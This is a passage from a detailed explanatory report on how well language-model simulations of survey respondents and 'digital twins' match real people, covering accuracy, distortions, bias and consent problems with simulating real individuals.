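The crude method has one unfair advantage because it finds the most common answer to each question from the participants' own answers. A researcher could have taken the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS instead. On the 132 questions where this comparison is possible, those answers were right 56.3 per cent of the time, against 57.2 per cent for the most common answers among the participants.

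That public survey also came closer to the participants' overall percentages than any simulation did, with a total variation distance of 0.071, compared with 0.106 for the combined simulation. The survey is therefore a better source than a simulation for how Americans as a whole answer existing GSS questions. Simulations are more useful for predicting which people give which answer, and perhaps for questions nobody has asked yet.

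A simulation's accuracy can exceed people's own consistency. Suppose someone answers a question at random, with an 80 per cent chance of saying yes each time. Two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. However, participants may remember their first answers after two weeks, which raises their consistency. A normalized accuracy of 1 is a useful reference point, but it doesn't mean that the simulation is perfect.

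### Finding answers and working them out

Interviews and surveys help with different questions. The interview simulations were 4.6 points more accurate than the survey simulations on people's background and work, while the survey simulations were 3.2 points more accurate on gender, sexuality and family. The survey simulations also lost more accuracy when Park and colleagues scored them against the answers people gave two weeks later (1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for interviews). Surveys may partly capture how a person happened to answer that day.

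A transcript can help a model in two ways. The model may retrieve an answer the person has already given, perhaps in reply to a quite different question, or infer the answer from something else they said. For example, one participant had "been on disability for about 17 years", so a model can infer that they have no supervisor at work.

To find out how often each is possible, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' transcripts and look for the answer to every GSS question. It found the answer stated for 10.5 per cent of the questions and implied for another 31 per cent. The combined share was 70 per cent for questions about facts and behaviour but only 26 per cent for those about political attitudes and voting.

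On the remaining questions, where the transcript neither stated nor implied an answer, interview simulations still beat demographic ones by 5 points. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval and inference don't explain the whole benefit. That may be right, but the same model labelled the transcripts and made the predictions. It may have based predictions on clues that it hadn't labelled as implying an answer.

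Another test removed a random 80 per cent of each interview's questions and replies. Accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so the shortened interview kept about three quarters of the full interview's lead over demographics. This would be surprising if the agents were accurate mainly because they retrieved answers stated in the interview. If people stated each fact only once, the cut would remove about 80 per cent of those answers.

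Researchers would have to hold short interviews to find out whether 24 minutes would do nearly as well as two hours. A random fifth of a long interview may work better than a short one, because it still touches on family, health, money and politics, and because people may say more after an hour of conversation than they would at the start.

The content of the interviews mattered more than the participants' wording. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7 per cent, close to the 69.4 per cent achieved with the full interviews.

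### Personality and money

Simulated Big Five scores correlated with participants' actual scores at 0.73 for agents built from demographics, 0.82 for surveys, 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for surveys and interviews combined. When participants retook the test, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

However, Park and colleagues calculated each of these correlations within one person, across that person's five traits. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a simulation that gives everyone this typical profile will correlate well with most of them. This probably explains how demographic simulations reached 0.73 even though their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no lower than the error from giving everyone the sample's average scores.

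Predicting which of two people is more extraverted is a harder test of the simulation. Across people, the interview simulations' trait scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the real ones, compared with 0.86 for the retest. The combined data reduced the average error from 0.65 to 0.47, about halfway to the retest's 0.30, so the improvement is smaller than a correlation of 0.86 suggests.

The economic games went much worse. They were:

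- **Dictator game:** the player divides $5 with a stranger, who has no say.
- **Trust game, first player:** the player sends any part of $3 to someone else, and the amount triples on the way.
- **Trust game, second player:** the player decides how much of the tripled money to return.
- **Public goods game:** each of four players has $4 and can put any of it into a pot, which doubles and is then split equally.
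- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a single round of the game described earlier, with payoffs of $2 to $8.

Two hours of conversation didn't improve predictions of people's choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined data. Predicting the sample's average choice in each game gives an error of 0.28.

The correlation across people in each game averaged 0.11 for interview simulations, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest. People are fairly inconsistent in these games, which limits how well any method can predict their choices, but the simulations captured little of what is stable in their behavior.

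This isn't surprising given what the interviews cover. No transcript stated how the person would play the games, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Still, many uses of simulation require predicting what people do, and the games are the study's closest test of this.

### Five experiments

The psychology experiments test whether simulations respond to a change of circumstances as people do. In each experiment, Park and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a condition and put that person's simulation in the same condition. The table compares the effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between conditions divided by the spread within them.

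| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in combined simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Do people focus more on blame when a nurse's harmful act was deliberate? | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Do people expect to mind missing a bonus less if a coin flip decided it? | 0.37 | 2.71 |
| Do people who recall stepping into friends' conflicts see more benefit in it than those who recall staying out? | 0.90 | 5.18 |
| Are people readier to harm a stranger for money if they know nothing personal about him? | 0.04 | −0.06 |
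| Are people with less power readier to trust a client with a free sample? | 0.33 | 1.62 |

Stanford HAI reported that the original agents, like the participants, replicated four of the five studies. The simulations again show a significant effect in the same four, but three of the effects are about five to seven times too large. The median ratio was 4.9 with the combined data and 8.2 with demographics alone. In the last experiment, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition made the same choice about whether to offer the free sample, and all but one of the 539 in the other condition made the opposite choice.

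Exaggeration on this scale could lead a researcher to recruit far too few people for a study. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the free-sample effect requires about 145 people in each condition, but a calculation based on the combined simulations would give eight.

Across the five experiments, the simulated and real effects have a correlation of 0.92. With so few experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The simulations rank the largest and smallest effects correctly but put the three in between in the wrong order. All five experiments come from papers published between 2015 and 2017, so the model's training data may have included the results.

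### The eight distortions

A simulated sample can be wrong as a whole even if it predicts many individual answers correctly. The revision measures eight ways in which this happens, most of which earlier critics had documented. The last column shows how much of the gap between demographic simulations and people the combined data closed:

share closed = (demographic − combined) ÷ (demographic − people)

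For the spread of answers, for example, this is (0.70 − 0.87) ÷ (0.70 − 1) ≈ 57 per cent.

| Distortion | What it measures | Demographic | Combined | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | Average error in a question's mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | Wasserstein distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
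| Over-constraint | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect-size inflation | Median ratio of simulated to real experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
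| Hyper-rationality | Average shift towards the most profitable choice in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median of the last column is 53.5 per cent. Even with the combined data, the simulated people are too predictable. Their attitudes are easier to guess from their ideology than real people's are.

Weaker correlations between questions don't by themselves show that a simulation is better. The persona simulations had weaker correlations than the combined ones, but Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, and the persona simulations also had the least varied answers and the lowest accuracy on the GSS.

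"Hyper-rationality" may also be the wrong name for the simulations' behaviour in the games. The measure counts only shifts towards the choice that would have earned the most money, and more than four fifths of the combined simulations' total comes from the public goods game. In that game, people put 74 per cent of their money into the pot and the simulations put in 56 per cent.

In the trust game, sending everything was the most profitable choice, because the second players returned nearly half of the tripled money. People sent 68 per cent and the simulations 52 per cent, so the simulations were less rational than people. When Park and colleagues gave the model no information about anyone, it put in or sent exactly half in both games. The simulations seem to have stayed close to that default, whether or not it was profitable.

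Richer data did make the simulations more specific to each person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with that uninformed model's answers 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person's 61 per cent. With the combined data, they agreed with the person more often (73 per cent) than with the uninformed model (64 per cent).

The results on fairness are mixed. The gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics alone to 5.2 with the combined data. But the gap between racial groups rose from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with interviews. The 3.6-point gap is about the same as the racial gap in how consistently people answered, so some groups may be harder to predict. Still, the increase complicates Stanford HAI's statement that interviews made the agents less biased.

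### A better model with narrower answers

Opus 5.5 was about 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the GSS whatever information it received. However, its demographic simulations had 70 per cent of the spread of people's answers, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4o's. Adding surveys and interviews didn't increase the spread with GPT-4o. The 57 per cent improvement in variance compression therefore partly corrects a problem that GPT-4o barely had.

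The newer model also exaggerates experimental effects more. With interviews, its median ratio was 5.2, against 3.3 for GPT-4o.

Consistency may explain part of the difference. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations twice, GPT-4o repeated 79 per cent of its answers, about as often as people do, while Opus 5.5 repeated 96 per cent. An inconsistent model gets more individual answers wrong, but its randomness spreads the answers out. After a statistical correction for inconsistency, the two models tracked people's GSS answers about equally well.

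### Training on other people's answers

Park and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights are public. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. The model therefore never trained on the person it had to predict, but did train on hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions.

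Given interviews and surveys, the trained model scored 75.2 per cent on the GSS, 2.5 points higher than Opus 5.5 with the same information and 6.2 points higher than before training. Given only demographics, it scored 62.2 per cent, so training did not make up for the lack of interviews and surveys.

The model also closed a median of 69.3 per cent of the distortion gaps, and its experimental effects were about the right size on average. But it had trained on other participants' responses to those experiments, and it predicted no effect for the coin-flip study. In the games, it gave nearly everyone the same answer. These results show what is possible when answers to the target question already exist, but not how the model would do on a new question.

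When such answers exist, a language model may not be necessary. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method that combines many small decision trees, matched 72.6 per cent of answers using people's demographics and other survey responses. Opus 5.5 did as well only when given both the survey and the interview. Trained on only 200 people's answers, the trees still reached 69.8 per cent, slightly more than the interview simulations. A researcher who can ask the question of 200 people with completed surveys therefore has a good alternative to interviewing everyone for two hours.

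The prompted model has the advantage of needing no answers to the target question. Once a person has been interviewed, asking their simulation more questions is also cheap. At list prices, answering the study's 244 questions cost $0.72 per simulated person, while each participant received $60 for the interview and first round of tests. Park and colleagues therefore recommend rich interviews for simulations meant for many different purposes.

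### Limits and competing interests

Every participant was an English-speaking American who had signed up for online research, and nearly everything the simulations predicted was an answer on a form. The main results come from one commercial model that its developer can change. The simulations did poorly at predicting how an experiment's effect differs between groups such as men and women. Simulations using the combined data showed 12 such differences, 11 of which did not appear among the participants, although the human sample may have been too small to detect some of them.

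The researchers preregistered their main tests, including the prediction that interviews would beat demographics and personas. They added the survey, combined and fine-tuned conditions and all eight distortion measures later, so the 72.8, 75.2 and 53.5 per cent figures did not come from preregistered tests.

Several of them also have a financial interest in simulating people. Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. According to their disclosure, they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The participants consented only to academic use of the data.

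The revision nevertheless reports much of the evidence against its own method, including the 59.3 per cent baseline and the failure in the games. But it can't provide an independent test, so studies of "digital twins" (simulations of specific people) by researchers with no stake in the result are especially valuable.

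## How simulated respondents fare in other tests

In tests by other teams, models have mostly predicted the average results of experiments well, but they have been much worse at predicting what a particular person, or the public in a particular month, would answer.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

The most encouraging result comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results* (*Nature*, 2026). The team compiled an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical experiment, randomly assigned groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. A message's effect is the difference it makes to the average answer, and the archive contains 469 such effects.

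Researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an invented participant, the material from one condition of an experiment and the answer scale, and had it simulate the person's response. The descriptions covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. The researchers then compared average simulated responses across conditions, as the original experimenters had done with people.

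The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that used a slightly different archive, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was also high for studies that hadn't been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers.

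The team also tested the model on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower here, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

Robb Willer is an author of both the earlier version and the interview study, so the two projects are not fully independent. But other researchers have had similar results. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. This was a single experiment, and the models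 forecast its results directly instead of playing the participants.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with three models. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects replicated. Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, replicated only 46 to 63 per cent of the time. An example is a message that persuades the young but not the old. Replication rates were also significantly lower for socially sensitive topics. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar pattern in a project that asked GPT-4 to choose the outcomes of 319 field experiments. GPT-4 chose correctly about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender or of non-Western countries.

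### The right order but the wrong size

The effects GPT-4 predicted in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz notes. In the replication of 156 experiments, the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the real ones.

*Validating language models as study participants*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, observes that papers often cite moderate or high correlations as evidence that simulated participants could transform behavioural science. But a correlation does not change if every prediction doubles. Suppose that a researcher wants to test one of three messages and that the simulation doubles every effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* (Cohen's *d*) at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher needs roughly

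people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| Message | Real effect | Simulated effect | People needed per group | People per group according to the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1,570 | 392 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 392 | 98 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 174 | 44 |

The correlation between the real and simulated effects is 1, and the researcher correctly learns that C is the best message. But because the simulation doubles the effects, the researcher plans a sample a quarter of the size needed. The chance of detecting the real effect falls from 80 to about 29 per cent, whichever message the researcher tests.

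With 98 people per group, the estimated effect of message B is significant only if it is at least 0.28. A significant published estimate would therefore exaggerate the true effect of 0.20 and appear to support the simulation.

Halving every prediction would solve the problem in this example, but that works only if the exaggeration is constant. In the interview study, the exaggeration varied widely between experiments. A researcher who doesn't know how much the predictions are exaggerated can use their ranking but should get the expected effect size from human data.

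### Digital twins and new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulations of real individuals in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public data set of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering. The questions cover demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and classic experiments on bias. To make each digital twin, they put all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt.

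They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, on topics ranging from luxury goods to algorithms that screen job applicants. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions. For each of 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, the researchers compared every person with their own twin:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between person and twin ÷ length of the answer scale)

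On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also measured whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people, using the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
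| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, the full twins were off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 1.6 for a model given no information about the person. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic ones. They ranked people better, but the correlation was still weak, at about 0.20.

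Twin-2K-500 had earlier reported an accuracy of 72 per cent on questions held back from the same survey, or 88 per cent relative to people's own consistency. The new figure of 0.748 is slightly higher, so the twins' accuracy did not fall on new questions. The baselines in the table show that such a figure means little without a comparison.

The correlation of 0.20 is hard to compare with most of the much higher correlations in the interview study, because those compare answers within one person. A closer comparison is the 0.64 that Park and colleagues report for GSS questions with ordered answers, when their simulations had both interviews and surveys. That figure estimates what the correlation would be if answers were on a continuous scale instead of a few coarse options, and such estimates tend to be higher than plain correlations.

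The most likely reason for the gap is that the GSS simulations received answers to closely related questions, while Peng and colleagues asked about topics the profiles barely covered. The choice of model may also matter. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models they tried did no better. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. Nobody has yet published the same test with the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which the interview study used.

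The twins' group averages also differed from the human averages, by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the averages of a random sample of about ten people would be roughly as close.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call their twins funhouse mirrors because the twins distort people in five recurring ways. First, the twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away).

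Simulated respondents also stereotype people. The twins built from all 500 answers were even closer to the twins built from demographics alone, at a distance of 0.132, which suggests that most of the answers made little difference.

These two comparisons are somewhat unfair to the twins. People's answers vary randomly in ways no profile can predict, so any simulation will differ from the person it is based on, but two simulations of the same person won't differ for that reason. Low variation also results partly from sensible prediction, because the safest guess is close to average when a profile contains few clues.

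The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a pattern called representation bias.

The twins also reported more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, more willingness to pay taxes for universal healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the project, describes a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people lead to more progressive answers.

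The fifth distortion was hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected facts that their human counterparts didn't know, and the twins didn't make two well-known errors that people make when comparing products. Peng and colleagues also tested for the default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed no default effect in a new version of the experiment but a strong one in the classic version, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A simulation that reproduces a well-known result may therefore fail to reproduce the same behaviour in an unfamiliar test.

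### The Pew test

Pew Research Center created a digital twin for each of several thousand members of its U.S. survey panel and had the twins retake three surveys from January, March and April 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that across nearly 300 questions, the twins' estimates differed from the real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

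According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the simulated twins of 6,700 people answered the January survey, 3,398 the March survey and 4,981 the April survey, and Pew weighted their answers as it would weight real ones. Because two twins with similar backgrounds could answer differently, Pew expected more variety than it would get by asking a model for overall percentages. But Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that the twins agreed with one another far more than people do.

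| Answer | U.S. adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the U.S. from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Canada has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump "not at all well" | 40% | 3% |

The twins often avoided the ends of a scale, as in the last row, but not consistently enough for a simple correction. Accuracy also depended on the model. Pew ran both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 for the January survey, and Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists different questions on which each came within 5 points of the real result. Nobody could have known which model to trust on which question without the real survey.

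The twins also missed changes in opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the twins' approval was 46 per cent both times. Reusing the previous poll's figure would have been only 3 points off each time (40 per cent from October for January, and 37 per cent from January for April), whereas the twins were 9 and then 12 points off.

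Verasight, a polling firm, found a similar weakness in its own experiments, reported in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Its twins were about 2 points off on questions that pollsters ask often and up to 12.8 points off on newer ones. Both organizations survey real people, so they too have an interest in the answer. But the pattern fits what a model can learn from its training text, which includes many old polls but nothing about later events.

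### How a group becomes flat

Most of the twins' error on Trump's approval came from Republicans. In April, 69 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican approved of him, compared with 88 per cent of their twins. For Democrats, the figures were 5 and 8 per cent. The gap between the parties was 64 points among people and 80 among twins. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes this kind of exaggerated difference between groups.

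Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) offer an explanation for such errors. They argue that a model asked to speak as a member of a group may give outsiders' views of that group, because the training text seldom indicates who wrote it. A wheelchair user who reviews a film usually has no reason to mention the wheelchair, while much of the text that mentions wheelchairs comes from people who have never used one. A prompt that begins "You are a wheelchair user" may therefore produce what other people imagine a wheelchair user's life is like.

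They also argue that models flatten groups, hiding the differences among members. The two problems can occur separately. For example, a model could give every simulated wheelchair user the opinion that is most common among real wheelchair users.

Pew's result for Republicans is consistent with an outsider's picture of uniformly loyal voters, but it could also reflect outdated information, since 84 per cent of Republicans did approve of Trump in early 2025. To test the first explanation properly, researchers need to compare the model's answers with those of group members and those of outsiders who imagine being members.

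Even if a simulation gets every group's percentages right, it may combine opinions incorrectly. Barrie and Cerina (2026) study the structure of beliefs, meaning which opinions go together in the same person. The invented figures below are for two policies, each of which half the population supports.

| | Support both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
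| Simulation | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

The totals show no error, since support for each policy is 50 per cent in both rows. But the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2 among people and 0.8 in the simulation. A campaign might want to reach voters who support only one of the policies, and they make up 40 per cent of the public but 10 per cent of the simulation. Over-correlated attitudes are among the eight distortions in the interview study, where richer information reduced but did not remove them.

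### The dispute over replacing participants

Simulation might solve polling's problem of low response rates. Verasight estimates that only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Simulated people always answer, and researchers can expose them to situations that would harm real people.

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing participants conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding that underlie research with people. Better accuracy would not fully answer this objection. Even if a simulated twin predicts a person's answers well, that person has no part in the research and cannot object to a question, withdraw, or tell the researchers that they are studying the wrong problem.

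In a paper for CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, Kapania and colleagues (2025) raise similar objections to using language models as participants in qualitative research. Interviewers in this kind of research often want to hear about experiences that nobody has thought to ask about, and a simulation built from existing text is poorly suited to supplying them. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, also gives ethical and scientific reasons for interviewing only real people.

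Anthis, Liu and colleagues defend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, but not as a replacement for human subjects. Anthis told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, in *Social science moves in silico* that another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026) does accept finely tuned models as substitutes for human subjects, mainly so that researchers can quickly test new experimental designs.

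The two sides disagree less about pilots than their papers' titles suggest, because a pilot normally leads to a study with people. But researchers also use pilots to choose what to test. If a model wrongly predicts that a message will fail with Black voters, researchers may drop the message and never discover the mistake. Such mistakes are especially hard to discover for the groups the model represents worst. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich whom taz quotes, also worries that results from synthetic data will become training material for the next generation of synthetic data.

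### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

The evidence is strongest for using simulated respondents to shortlist written messages or survey treatments for a general American audience before testing the best ones on people. Shortlisting requires only an approximate ranking, which GPT-4 supplied in the *Nature* study. The human experiment then measures the size of the effect.

Researchers can also combine predictions with a human sample instead of replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several methods of this kind make an estimate more precise. In a simple version, a researcher surveys some people and simulates both them and a much larger group:

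estimate = average human answer + λ × (average prediction for the larger group − average prediction for the people surveyed)

The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the model overstates everyone's approval of the president by 12 points, the error appears in both averages and cancels out.

The benefit depends on how well the predictions distinguish one person from another. With the best λ and a very large simulated group, a survey of *n* people becomes as precise as an ordinary survey of n ÷ (1 − r²) people, where *r* is the correlation across people. At the correlation of 0.20 reported by Peng and colleagues, a survey of 500 people would be as precise as an ordinary survey of about 521, which would hardly justify the effort. At a correlation of 0.64, the equivalent would be about 847.

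Real data can also help a model as a starting point. In Imam's European test, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 started from the national result and got the direction of group differences right about 79 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simple statistical model based on each group's past answers. Imam also used his own commercial model to predict how passengers would respond to the closure of a metro line. It predicted that 11.8 per cent would change their behaviour when it started from a conventional estimate of 9.3 per cent, and 45 per cent when it didn't have that estimate. The closure hasn't happened yet, but Imam has recorded the 11.8 per cent prediction in a form he can't later alter.

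The evidence for simulated respondents is weakest when they are used to poll current opinion without new human answers, predict what one person will do in an unfamiliar situation, or find out how a treatment affects different groups. A substitute for people would also be most valuable in these cases, because a pollster who already has last month's result, or a company that already knows what its customers did, needs a simulation much less.

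## Consent, impersonation and misuse when the simulated person is real

A simulation of a real person can harm them even when it is accurate, because it may reveal things they chose not to disclose. An inaccurate one may attribute opinions to them that they don't hold. University researchers manage these risks mainly through consent, a procedure designed for studies in which people answer the questions themselves.

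### What the 1,052 participants agreed to

Park and colleagues worked on the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months, because a two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous. Software replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but the researchers still warned people that their personal history or political views might leak as others used the simulations.

The research team also told participants that their data would go into AI models that simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions, and that other researchers might get access for academic purposes only. Participants can still withdraw at any time. The team promises to honour removal requests "to the best of our ability" for 25 years, by which time the youngest participants, who were 18, will be about 43. It also promises to tell participants about advances in the models that affect their privacy.

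In 2024, the researchers planned to let others use the simulations through an "agent bank", with safeguards modelled partly on those of genome banks. The 2026 revision describes a different arrangement.

| Material | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview transcripts | Release a sample to show the format | Not public |
| Simulated answers to the study's own questions | Averages for academics who sign an agreement | Each simulation's answers, for academics who go through an access process |
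| Simulated answers to new questions | Individual answers for researchers with an approved project | No such access in the data statement |

According to the 2024 plan, new questions are risky because someone who can ask a simulation anything may be able to identify the participant without seeing the transcript. In the plan's worst case, someone manipulates a simulation into making defamatory statements and attributes them to the real person.

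The 2026 arrangement avoids both problems, but academics can now obtain each participant's survey answers and a table of demographics. The researchers have removed identifying details, yet a long list of one person's answers can still identify them more easily than an average can. The restrictions also protect only these 1,052 people. The code for building such simulations is public, and anyone with an interview transcript can use it.

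### Why research consent fits badly

In an ordinary survey, people see each question and can skip it. Participants in this study kept some of that control, because the AI interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons. But the simulation has instructions to answer as the person would. If a participant declined to talk about her marriage, a researcher could still ask her simulation about it, and the model would guess.

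A model's guesses about a participant can be well founded, since interview transcripts often imply answers that the participant never stated. People can decide what to tell an interviewer, but they can't easily foresee what a model will infer from it.

Newer models can also infer more from an interview than the models available when it was recorded. Opus 5.5 predicted people's survey answers better than GPT-4o did from the same transcripts. The researchers had warned participants that the models might become more powerful, and within two years they did. But nobody could yet measure that risk when participants accepted it in 2024.

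The interviews also describe people who never consented to being included. A transcript may contain a good deal about a participant's former husband or sick mother, and replacing their names doesn't give them a choice about whether that information is used.

Withdrawal works well for a simulation that consists of a transcript in a prompt, because deleting the transcript ends the simulation. It works less well for copies of simulated answers that other researchers have downloaded. Withdrawal is hardest for a trained model, such as the version of Qwen that the team trained on participants' answers. Deleting someone's answers from the training file doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them, so the reliable remedy is to retrain it without those answers. Published averages matter much less, since one person in 1,052 barely changes them.

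### Commercial panels

Park's company, Simile, sells access to simulated populations. It has raised more than $300 million, according to Turing Post. The consent terms for the Stanford interviews bar Simile from using them, so it recruits its own participants.

Park described Simile's process in *Simulation*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. A client names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits people who fit, with their consent and in return for incentives, and builds models from their data. The client can then give the models survey questions, behavioural experiments or competing versions of a product. Simile collects data on tens of thousands of people a week, and its partners' panels give it access to tens of millions.

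Park said that Simile cares a lot about consent, and that people know they are joining a community in which they share data and "have themselves represented in different forms". That description is very broad. When a host asked whether the company could reuse one person in all later studies, Park said yes.

In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he explained that the company looks for the most revealing questions it can ask in, say, 15 minutes, then uses the answers to simulate responses on subjects far from the original one. Gizmodo, citing a profile in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that customers can "ask infinite questions of their AI people". The product is therefore designed to have simulations answer questions that the real people were never asked.

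Reuse also assumes that people stay much the same. Park told Latent Space that some things change, such as how often someone visits a pharmacy, but that traits like risk tolerance don't. His own study didn't measure risk tolerance, but participants' choices in its economic games were fairly inconsistent after only two weeks, which gives some reason for caution. A panel member may also change her mind about a policy, and the simulation will still reflect her old view until someone collects new data.

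Park's best argument for the business is that companies make many decisions every day without consulting anyone. He points out that nobody would answer a thousand survey questions for one company, whereas a simulation can represent people whenever a decision affects them. This is reasonable when the alternative is a manager's guess, but people can normally object to how they are represented. A panel member who doesn't know what her simulation was asked can't correct its answers, and simulations of individuals are often wrong.

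Consent is even harder when the data come from a company's existing customers. Park told Sequoia Capital that clients such as CVS, which he said has perhaps 90 million customers, want to know how to use their own records to improve simulations. He spoke of doing this responsibly and described it as a continuing conversation. CVS's pharmacy records can reveal customers' illnesses, and people who buy medicine there haven't agreed to be simulated by doing so.

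Simile's long-term goal is to simulate all eight billion people on Earth, but the company could not realistically recruit each of them. It may not need to, because it trains separate models for populations and individuals. A population model can estimate how young Californians would answer without claiming to represent any particular person. This reduces the threat to individual privacy, but the model could still misrepresent whole groups.

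For now, Simile sets many of its own limits. Park said that the company had not worked deeply in politics and wanted guardrails first. That is a sensible business decision, but the company can reverse it. Gallup, its partner, is independently testing the simulated responses. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, still list transparency and ethical use among the open questions.

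### Clones that nobody authorized

In October 2024, an automatic alert led Drew Crecente to a chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, Jennifer Ann Crecente. Her ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had made the chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots for others to talk to.

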